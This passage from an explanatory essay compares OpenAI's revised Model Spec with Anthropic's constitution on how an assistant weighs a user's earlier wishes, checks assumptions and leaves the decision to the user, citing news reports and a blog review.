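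OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, one of the five values, which the company describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

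Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of the model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. By this standard, the assistant could bring up the woman's 10% when she asks for help with her budget, but could not include it in the budget without telling her.

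*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a rule closer to her problem. When it seems that someone might not endorse a request on reflection, the model should check with them. Checking is much weaker than overruling, so if she confirmed in March that she wanted to cancel, the model would presumably have to cancel.

Both companies thus seem to favour something like the table's third row, in which the assistant raises the question and the woman decides. But OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic says Claude might not always live up to its constitution.
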